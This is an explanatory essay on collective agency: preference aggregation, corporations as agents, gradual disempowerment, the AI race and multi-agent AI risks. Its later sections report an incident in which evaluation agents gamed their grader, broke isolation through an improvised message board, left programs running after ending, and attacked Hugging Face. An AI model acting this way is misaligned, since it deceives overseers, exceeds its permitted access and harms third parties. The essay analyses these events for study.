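Some of these difficulties arise only because developers want a single set of scores for everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that learns several reward models whose combined choices match those of the population. If 55 percent of people rank the answers A, B, C and 45 percent rank them B, C, A, two reward models weighted 55 and 45 percent exactly reproduce how people split on each pair of answers. A chatbot could then show both favourite answers, A and B, choose between them at random, or give each user the one that suits them.

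Personalisation of this kind can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, so some researchers want limits on it. It also works only when one person's answer has little effect on anyone else. An AI system can explain a disputed election differently to different voters, but it cannot give each group in the first example the project it wants first. Whether humanity has a single will matters most for choices like this, which bind everyone.

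## What if institutions pursue outcomes that people do not want?

Companies and governments build and run most AI systems, so their aims may matter as much as any rule for combining people's wishes. Some writers think these institutions are already powerful artificial agents whose aims differ from those of the people they affect.

### Are companies already superintelligent?

*The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") describes a company as an AI made of people, with goals that may differ from theirs. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* points out that corporations have legal rights and pursue their missions without caring about anyone, but have also done a great deal of good.

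Tobacco companies fit this description well. They spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes to smoking. When the United States banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, they put more money into sponsoring sport. This meets our test for having a goal, which was finding another way when the usual one is blocked. States can meet it too, since a state may pursue a border claim by war, treaty and settlement long after the officials who first made the claim have died.

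Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that companies are not superintelligent, because on most tasks they cannot outthink their best members. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its strongest Go player to compete, but thousands of colleagues would hardly have improved her moves. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against "the World", a large crowd that chose its moves together. Companies do far better than individuals on work that people can divide up, such as designing an airliner. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go, and that companies often plan worse than their chief executives.

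Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* argues that companies don't always find the best way to reach their goals. If they did, anyone could get the best nuclear plant that humans can imagine by paying a company under the right contract, but nobody can.

Companies also don't pursue their goals wholeheartedly. An executive may pass up a profitable deal because she fears a lawsuit. If managers had a rival's chief executive killed, the shareholders would get much of the benefit while the managers risked prison. Even a tobacco company's staff would refuse to carry out a plan that killed everyone, including themselves.

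Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence is convincing, but a company doesn't need to outthink its best members to have a goal or do great harm. The argument also depends on companies being made up of people, who think at human speed, explain things to one another in words and sometimes refuse orders. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI systems could operate without these three limits.

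### Three ways to pollute a river

An institution's own goal is only one possible cause of results that people don't want. Suppose tannery waste pollutes a town's river, although almost everyone in the town wants it clean. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The organisation has its own goal.** The town's only tannery has a rule that output must grow every year, and its board replaces any manager who misses the target. Every manager and board member would privately prefer a clean river.
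- **The leadership is unaccountable.** One owner runs the tannery for her own profit, and nobody can sue her or vote her out.
- **Nobody can leave the competition.** Ten tanneries sell hides at 100 each and make a profit of 5. Treating the waste would cost 8 per hide, so a tannery that did it alone would lose 3 on each hide and eventually close. If all ten did it, they could raise the price by 8 and earn what they earn now.

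Replacing the managers of the tannery with the growth rule won't help until someone changes the rule. A kinder owner could clean up the second tannery. But ten kind owners would still pollute the river, so the town would need a law that bound them all. Their pollution, like the fishing crews' second boats, is a result of competition and not a goal.

Real cases are often a mixture, and leaders have a reason to blame competition for things they want to do anyway.

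### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever rebels.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. Shops sell people coffee because people have money, and most have it because they can do useful work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, which limits the damage they can do. People also control institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may matter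 more. We rarely notice this need because we have never seen a society without it.

AI could remove institutions' need for people. A company can copy an AI worker in moments and run it all night, whereas a person takes years to train. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that does not. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they also stop training for it, which speeds up the change.

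Suppose a government collects 80 billion a year from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on AI companies. A general strike could cut its revenue by up to 80 percent. Later, it collects 5 billion from wages and 295 billion from AI companies that need almost no workers. The government has three times as much revenue and may be more generous, but a strike could now cut that revenue by less than 2 percent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less weight to what their citizens want.

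Changes in one institution then strengthen changes in the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation. Even a remedy in one institution can shift the problem to another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, nobody starves, but economic power shifts from citizens to the state.

In the milder version of the outcome, people stay rich but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the worse version, people eventually can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

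People could lose influence without anyone asking for it, even if every AI system obeyed its user. A finance minister might ask for more revenue, a manager for lower costs and an editor for more readers, and their systems would do as they were told.

### Could people keep control?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not make people better off as past technology usually has, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, while AI may take over the complex ones too.

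If AI systems are aligned, people could also ask them for advice and have them negotiate on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such "AI delegates", but they think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. Advice alone wouldn't save the river, because the ten tannery owners already know why it is dirty. Delegates that could make binding agreements would be much more useful. They might bargain quickly and cheaply enough to reach deals that would be far too expensive for people to negotiate, such as a contract among all the world's wheat traders. This seems the most promising reply, though it works only if courts or governments still enforce the agreements.

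Voters and owners would also keep their formal powers. A majority could tax AI companies heavily, and shareholders could dismiss a board. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections may continue but decide less and less, because politicians would depend on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. On ownership, they cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. But many of those landowners stayed rich for generations, so the example supports the milder outcome better than the worse one.

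The historical evidence is mixed on whether institutions treat people well because they need them. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although it still taxes its citizens heavily. Slave-owning states depended on the labour of the people they enslaved, so being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have committed atrocities while relying on people, but argue that this reliance still set a limit, because such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

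*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might cause unrest or a financial crash, and either could stop the investment that AI progress depends on. The objection matters because the argument works only if AI replaces people in nearly every role. If progress stalled halfway, the people institutions still needed would keep some bargaining power.

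Countries could also limit AI's role by law, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. The more value a country gives up by limiting AI, the more companies gain by evading the limit, and a country that acts alone may fall behind the others.

### An unwanted race

AI development in 2026 is a real example of competition that participants say they cannot leave on their own. In February, the AI company Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model without adequate safeguards, and no longer committed to pausing if it lacked a significant lead. Frontier Voices quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

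In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for an actual slowdown. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly supported slowing down.

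Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. One company might rate the outcomes as follows, using invented numbers.

| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| **This company slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **This company races** | 4 | 1 |

Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed down. A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down better in both columns.

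We can explain this race without supposing that the AI industry is an agent that wants it. Such an agent would try to evade any limit that bound everyone, but many leading figures in the industry are asking for such a limit. Changing leaders hasn't ended the race. Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 because he doubted its commitment to safety, and according to Frontier Voices, he now makes the same kind of compromise.

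This evidence is limited, because companies give up little by calling for a slowdown. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked.

The remedy depends on what the participants want. Anthropic has stated that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. If that is true, the value it places on racing while the others slow down must be below 3, perhaps 2. If every company had the same preferences, slowing down together would be stable once each could check on the others, and evaluators inside the companies might be almost enough. If the value is 4, evaluators could catch a company that cheated, but companies would still be tempted to cheat unless someone punished them for it.

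A participant that expects to win may prefer the race to a joint slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that President Trump rejected slowing down because the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to stay ahead, while China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Better verification won't persuade a government that would rather win than slow down together.

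American competition law also makes it harder for AI companies to agree to pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help prove that the companies had made such an agreement. A law requiring every developer to stop at a specified level of capability would largely avoid the problem. Purely voluntary pauses are legally safer, but no company paused in 2023 after tens of thousands of people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause.

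Competition doesn't remove a company's responsibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He grants that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic then encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Both effects are plausible, but only a limit on everyone would reduce the pressure to race.

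### Controlling managers and controlling AI

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which resembles AI alignment. For example, shareholders (the principals) want managers (their agents) to serve shareholders' interests, but managers know more about the business and have interests of their own.

Shareholders use several safeguards because each has gaps. If they pay a manager a bonus for this year's profit, she may cancel research that would have paid off in ten years, so the board also reviews her plans, and the law requires her to act in the company's interests. An AI system can exploit a badly chosen reward in a similar way. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents tried to hack into the program that graded their performance.

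Comparing AI systems to managers is useful for designing safeguards, but many safeguards that work on managers depend on their being human. A manager can lose her job, her savings or her freedom, and she needs colleagues who may refuse to help her. An AI system may not care about any of those losses and could work with thousands of copies of itself. However, developers have some advantages over shareholders, since they can retrain an AI system, study its internal workings and test copies of it in situations that they would never be allowed to create for a manager.

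Corporate governance also mainly protects shareholders. If the managers of the ten tanneries all obeyed their owners perfectly, there would be no principal-agent problem, but the tanneries would still pollute the river. Replacing the managers with perfectly obedient AI systems would not stop the pollution either.

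## Can many AI systems together form an agent that nobody designed?

A group of AI systems working together may pursue something that none of their owners asked for. Developers use the term "AI agent" for a language model that can use tools and work through long tasks, whether or not it would pass the tests for agency described earlier. These AI agents increasingly hand work to one another, and some researchers think a network of them could become highly capable before any single system does.

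### Intelligence spread over a network

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that it will arrive as one system, which its developer can test before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may instead appear first in a group of more limited AI agents with complementary skills. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

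In their example, four AI agents produce a financial report. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, and agent D writes code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

The main argument for the hypothesis is economic. Companies won't pay for the best general model when a cheap specialised one is good enough, so there will be many specialists, and common communication standards make them easy to combine. A better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make the network more capable. Since nobody built the network as a single system, people might not notice the change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but no single agent can.

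*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee, so big companies need layers of managers, but an AI chief executive might need far fewer. However, Genewein and colleagues think today's AI groups often benefit only from doing many things at once, whereas human organisations also benefit from specialisation. They consider it an open question how much more copies of one language model can achieve together than separately.

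Nobody knows whether a network of AI systems will reach general intelligence before a single model does. A single model may be first if such models improve fast enough. But people would probably connect these models to one another too, so the safety problem doesn't depend on which comes first.

### Safe members, unsafe group

Suppose a company has two AI agents that answer questions about pay. Neither will reveal any one person's salary, but both will give averages for groups of at least five. One reports that the ten people in a team earn 50,000 on average, or 500,000 in total. The other reports that the nine who were there last year earn 48,000 on average, or 432,000 in total. Anyone who has both answers can work out that the newcomer earns 68,000.

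A developer who tested each agent separately would find that it always kept salaries private. Testing the two together would reveal the problem, but a company with 20 agents has more than a million possible groups of two or more. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is safe.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues list three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Agents that want the same thing may fail to coordinate, agents that want different things may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete or work separately. The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely:

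- agents know different things;
- small changes spread through the network;
- competition selects for unwanted behaviour;
- agents' responses to one another make the system unstable;
- agents cannot make credible promises;
- new goals or abilities emerge in the group;
- connections between agents create new security weaknesses.

The salary example can be explained by a new ability alone, since neither agent wanted to reveal anything. A group that developed a new goal would be harder to manage, because it might find another way to reach that goal if someone blocked the first.

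### Experiments on groups of language models

Some interactions make AI agents more alike. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired up language models and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Groups settled on one name, although no model could see the whole group. Groups could also develop a strong preference for certain names even when individual models had none, so testing the models one at a time would have missed the group's preference.

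*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which agents do better by acting differently from one another. Ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 53. If all ten agents guess the same whole number, they can't reach it, because the total will be a multiple of ten, but they can if seven guess 5 and three guess 6.

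Riedl wanted to know whether the agents formed an integrated group or just reacted to the same feedback. One of his measures takes two agents and asks how much their present guesses reveal about their next ones. It divides this information into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

Here X₁ and X₂ are the two present guesses, and T is the next pair of guesses. U₁ is the information about T that only X₁ gives, and U₂ is the information that only X₂ gives. R, the redundancy, is the information that either guess gives by itself. S, the synergy, is the information that the two guesses give only in combination. For example, seeing one of two tossed coins tells you nothing about whether they match, but seeing both settles it, so all the information is synergy. Two identical thermometers in the same room give only redundancy.

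Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 under each of three sets of instructions. He compared the results with shuffled data, in which guesses no longer belonged to the same agents or no longer lined up in time.

| Instructions | Lasting differences between agents | Do three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | Fewest, mostly from chance | No |
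| Rules and a personality for each agent | More | No |
| Rules, a personality, and advice to think about what others might do | Most | Yes |

Only the third set produced both distinct roles and alignment with the group's target. Personalities alone gave the agents stable differences but did not coordinate those differences. Even in the third set, a third agent's guess added almost no information beyond that from the best pair, so the groups' stability came mostly from agents aligning with the same feedback.

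The evidence for synergy is statistical and fairly weak for any particular group. Riedl tested whether the whole group's error predicted its next error better than the members' separate guesses did. Only about 3.5 percent of groups passed at the 5 percent level, which is no more than chance would produce, but the effect was highly significant when all the groups were pooled. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three sets of instructions. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, but neither alone predicted success. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this to mean that coordination needs shared goals as well as complementary roles.

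Three other large models gave similar results, but a small one mostly failed to develop useful differences. One reasoning model sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to reconcile its own strategy with the group's feedback. Riedl warns that synergy isn't evidence of sophisticated thought, since much simpler systems have it too. Because he supplied the personalities and the advice, the experiment shows that a designer can encourage a division of labour, but it doesn't show that one would arise unprompted.

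### The message board

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well they can break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

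The shared aim grew out of a problem that many agents had separately. To pass, an agent had to obtain a secret code by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could work out the codes directly. But they believed the grading program would check how they had obtained them, so they set out to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI did not check how codes were obtained, so the agents could have passed just by submitting them.

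Roles developed quickly. The first message on the main board was a request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted there. The next morning a new agent appeared with the same task as the board's founder and much more time to run, so the founder handed over its notes. The new agent chose to delegate. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the new agent. Other agents became recruiters or looked after shared tools, and different coordinators led most of the attack on Hugging Face.

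The agents also developed rules to avoid interfering with one another, using words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner". In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then went ahead.

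Some agents took risks for the group. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe the grading by itself. Several agents therefore left behind programs that would report to the board after they stopped, even though a malfunction could have made the agents fail. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment and then tried to delay. It decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise, although METR could not confirm that it did so. Through such experiments, the agents together learned things that none could have learned alone, much as groups of ants had a memory that single ants lacked.

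Some of the details may be unreliable. The records were so long that METR used AI agents to read most of them, and it warns that these agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. An agent's written reasoning may also not be what caused its actions.

### Was the board an agent?

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that the AI agents created a social order with coordinators but no sovereign leader. Their conventions began as things individual agents did and others copied, and later arrivals treated them as reasons to act or hold back. The order outlasted individual agents because agents handed over their projects and notes to others. Grinbaum places this order between a corporate agent and a statistical total.

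Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels become a group by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The agents' records contain no such founding moment, but he expects people to invent one, because a story with a beginning and a main character is easier to understand than 70,000 messages and files. Within days, journalists were writing about a "swarm" and a "hive mind".

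On the predictive view, we should ask whether treating the board as one agent lets us predict more than treating its members as agents. If we assume the board wanted to fool the grading program, we would expect it to try several methods and switch when one stalled, which it did. But most of its members wanted the same thing, so we could have predicted this from what the members wanted.

The group description is more plausible for the agents that took risks for others, since an agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing by helping. But a general habit of helping other agents would also lead to this behaviour, and is a simpler explanation. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, and many of the agents that took risks believed they had already spoiled their own chances.

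Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, probably because of an outside process. The main coordinators of the attack were among those that disappeared around then. Activity on the board fell sharply, which suggests that the group depended heavily on particular members, whereas a well-organised company would replace lost managers and carry on. But the remaining agents also had less reason to continue, because the attack had produced little of use for fooling the grading program, and a new coordinator did emerge the next day.

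The board had some of what List and Pettit require. Its stored notes worked like beliefs, and new agents picked up the false belief about the grading from them. Its projects worked like goals, and its members could act on both. But it lacked a settled way of deciding what the whole board accepted. Agents sometimes broke one another's HOLDs, and nothing prevented two of them from acting on contradictory messages. Grinbaum doesn't claim that the board met the philosophical conditions either. It probably came close to passing the predictive test for a few days, but it fell well short of List and Pettit's conditions.

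### Would copies have done the same anyway?

About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and often faced the same obstacle, so they may have acted alike without forming a group. A reader's comment on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, similarly suggests that each system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating or hiding information helped it do so.

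Some of METR's findings support this. Two agents invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and the second apparently didn't copy the first. Other agents had set up a separate message board before the main one existed. METR also had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the grading program or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labour and 21 mentioned helping others.

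However, the agents did not act independently. After one agent confirmed on the board that a method worked, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. Copies of one model also did different jobs, depending on what they had read and how much longer they could run. Those with little time left volunteered for risky experiments, while several with more time became coordinators. Similarity is a poor argument against collective agency anyway, since biologists regard groups of clones as the clearest candidates for group adaptation.

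The agents' similarity explains why they so easily came to share an aim, but it explains their division of labour less well. One could test how much the group mattered by giving copies of the same model the same tasks and notes, but no way to communicate. If most still tried to attack Hugging Face, the group would add little to the explanation. Such a test is unlikely soon, because OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it.

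### The automated firm

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to form fully automated firms as well as markets. Suppose two AI agents handle refunds for a subscription company. The support agent must end every conversation within five minutes. The billing agent must pay a refund whenever support has confirmed a fault, and send all other requests back to support. Confirming a fault takes ten minutes, so support keeps running out of time before it can confirm one. Each month 1,000 customers are owed refunds of 30 each, and 900 of them give up.

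Both agents follow their instructions and tell customers the truth. The company looks aligned with its owner, who wants customers to get their refunds, if we describe it agent by agent. But as a whole, it keeps 27,000 a month in refunds that it owes. A developer who checked the agents and a regulator who checked the refunds could therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

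We can use the earlier test to tell whether keeping the money is the company's goal. Suppose the owner raises the time limit to fifteen minutes. If customers then get their refunds, the missing money was only a result of badly chosen rules. If a third agent responds by demanding documents that customers rarely have, and refunds fall again, we would have some evidence of a goal, and the owner would need to change more than one rule.

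A firm can also behave better than its members. If one agent inflates bills and another corrects them all, customers pay the right amount. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards at several levels, including rules for trade between agents, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. They also recommend isolating networks of agents from the open internet and having people check outputs before they affect the outside world. The Hugging Face incident shows that isolation is difficult, because the agents communicated through a store of software packages that OpenAI had provided for their work.

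### Who is responsible in a mixed group?

People may work inside such networks too. Tomašev and colleagues describe a network in which AI agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow tasks. They warn of the "problem of many hands", in which so many contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold anyone accountable.

Suppose the subscription company hires a woman to approve every refund that its agents propose. She could reject a mistaken payment, but she would never see the 900 customers who gave up, so it would be unfair to blame her because she was "in the loop". The owner is much more responsible, having chosen the agents' instructions and being able to see the totals and change the rules. If a software supplier had chosen the instructions and hidden the totals, the supplier would bear much of the responsibility.

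Grinbaum argues that responsibility for AI collectives stays with the people who design and deploy them, and that talk of a "rogue AI collective" may draw attention away from those people. In the Hugging Face case, people at OpenAI made identifiable decisions. They paused some evaluations in early July, after heavy activity by the company's agents caused an outage in the same software store, and approved a restart on 7 July. METR's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so it doesn't settle how much blame the company deserves. The board itself could not have paid a fine or answered for the harm, because it had no property or fixed membership, and many of its members had stopped running before Hugging Face shut out the rest.
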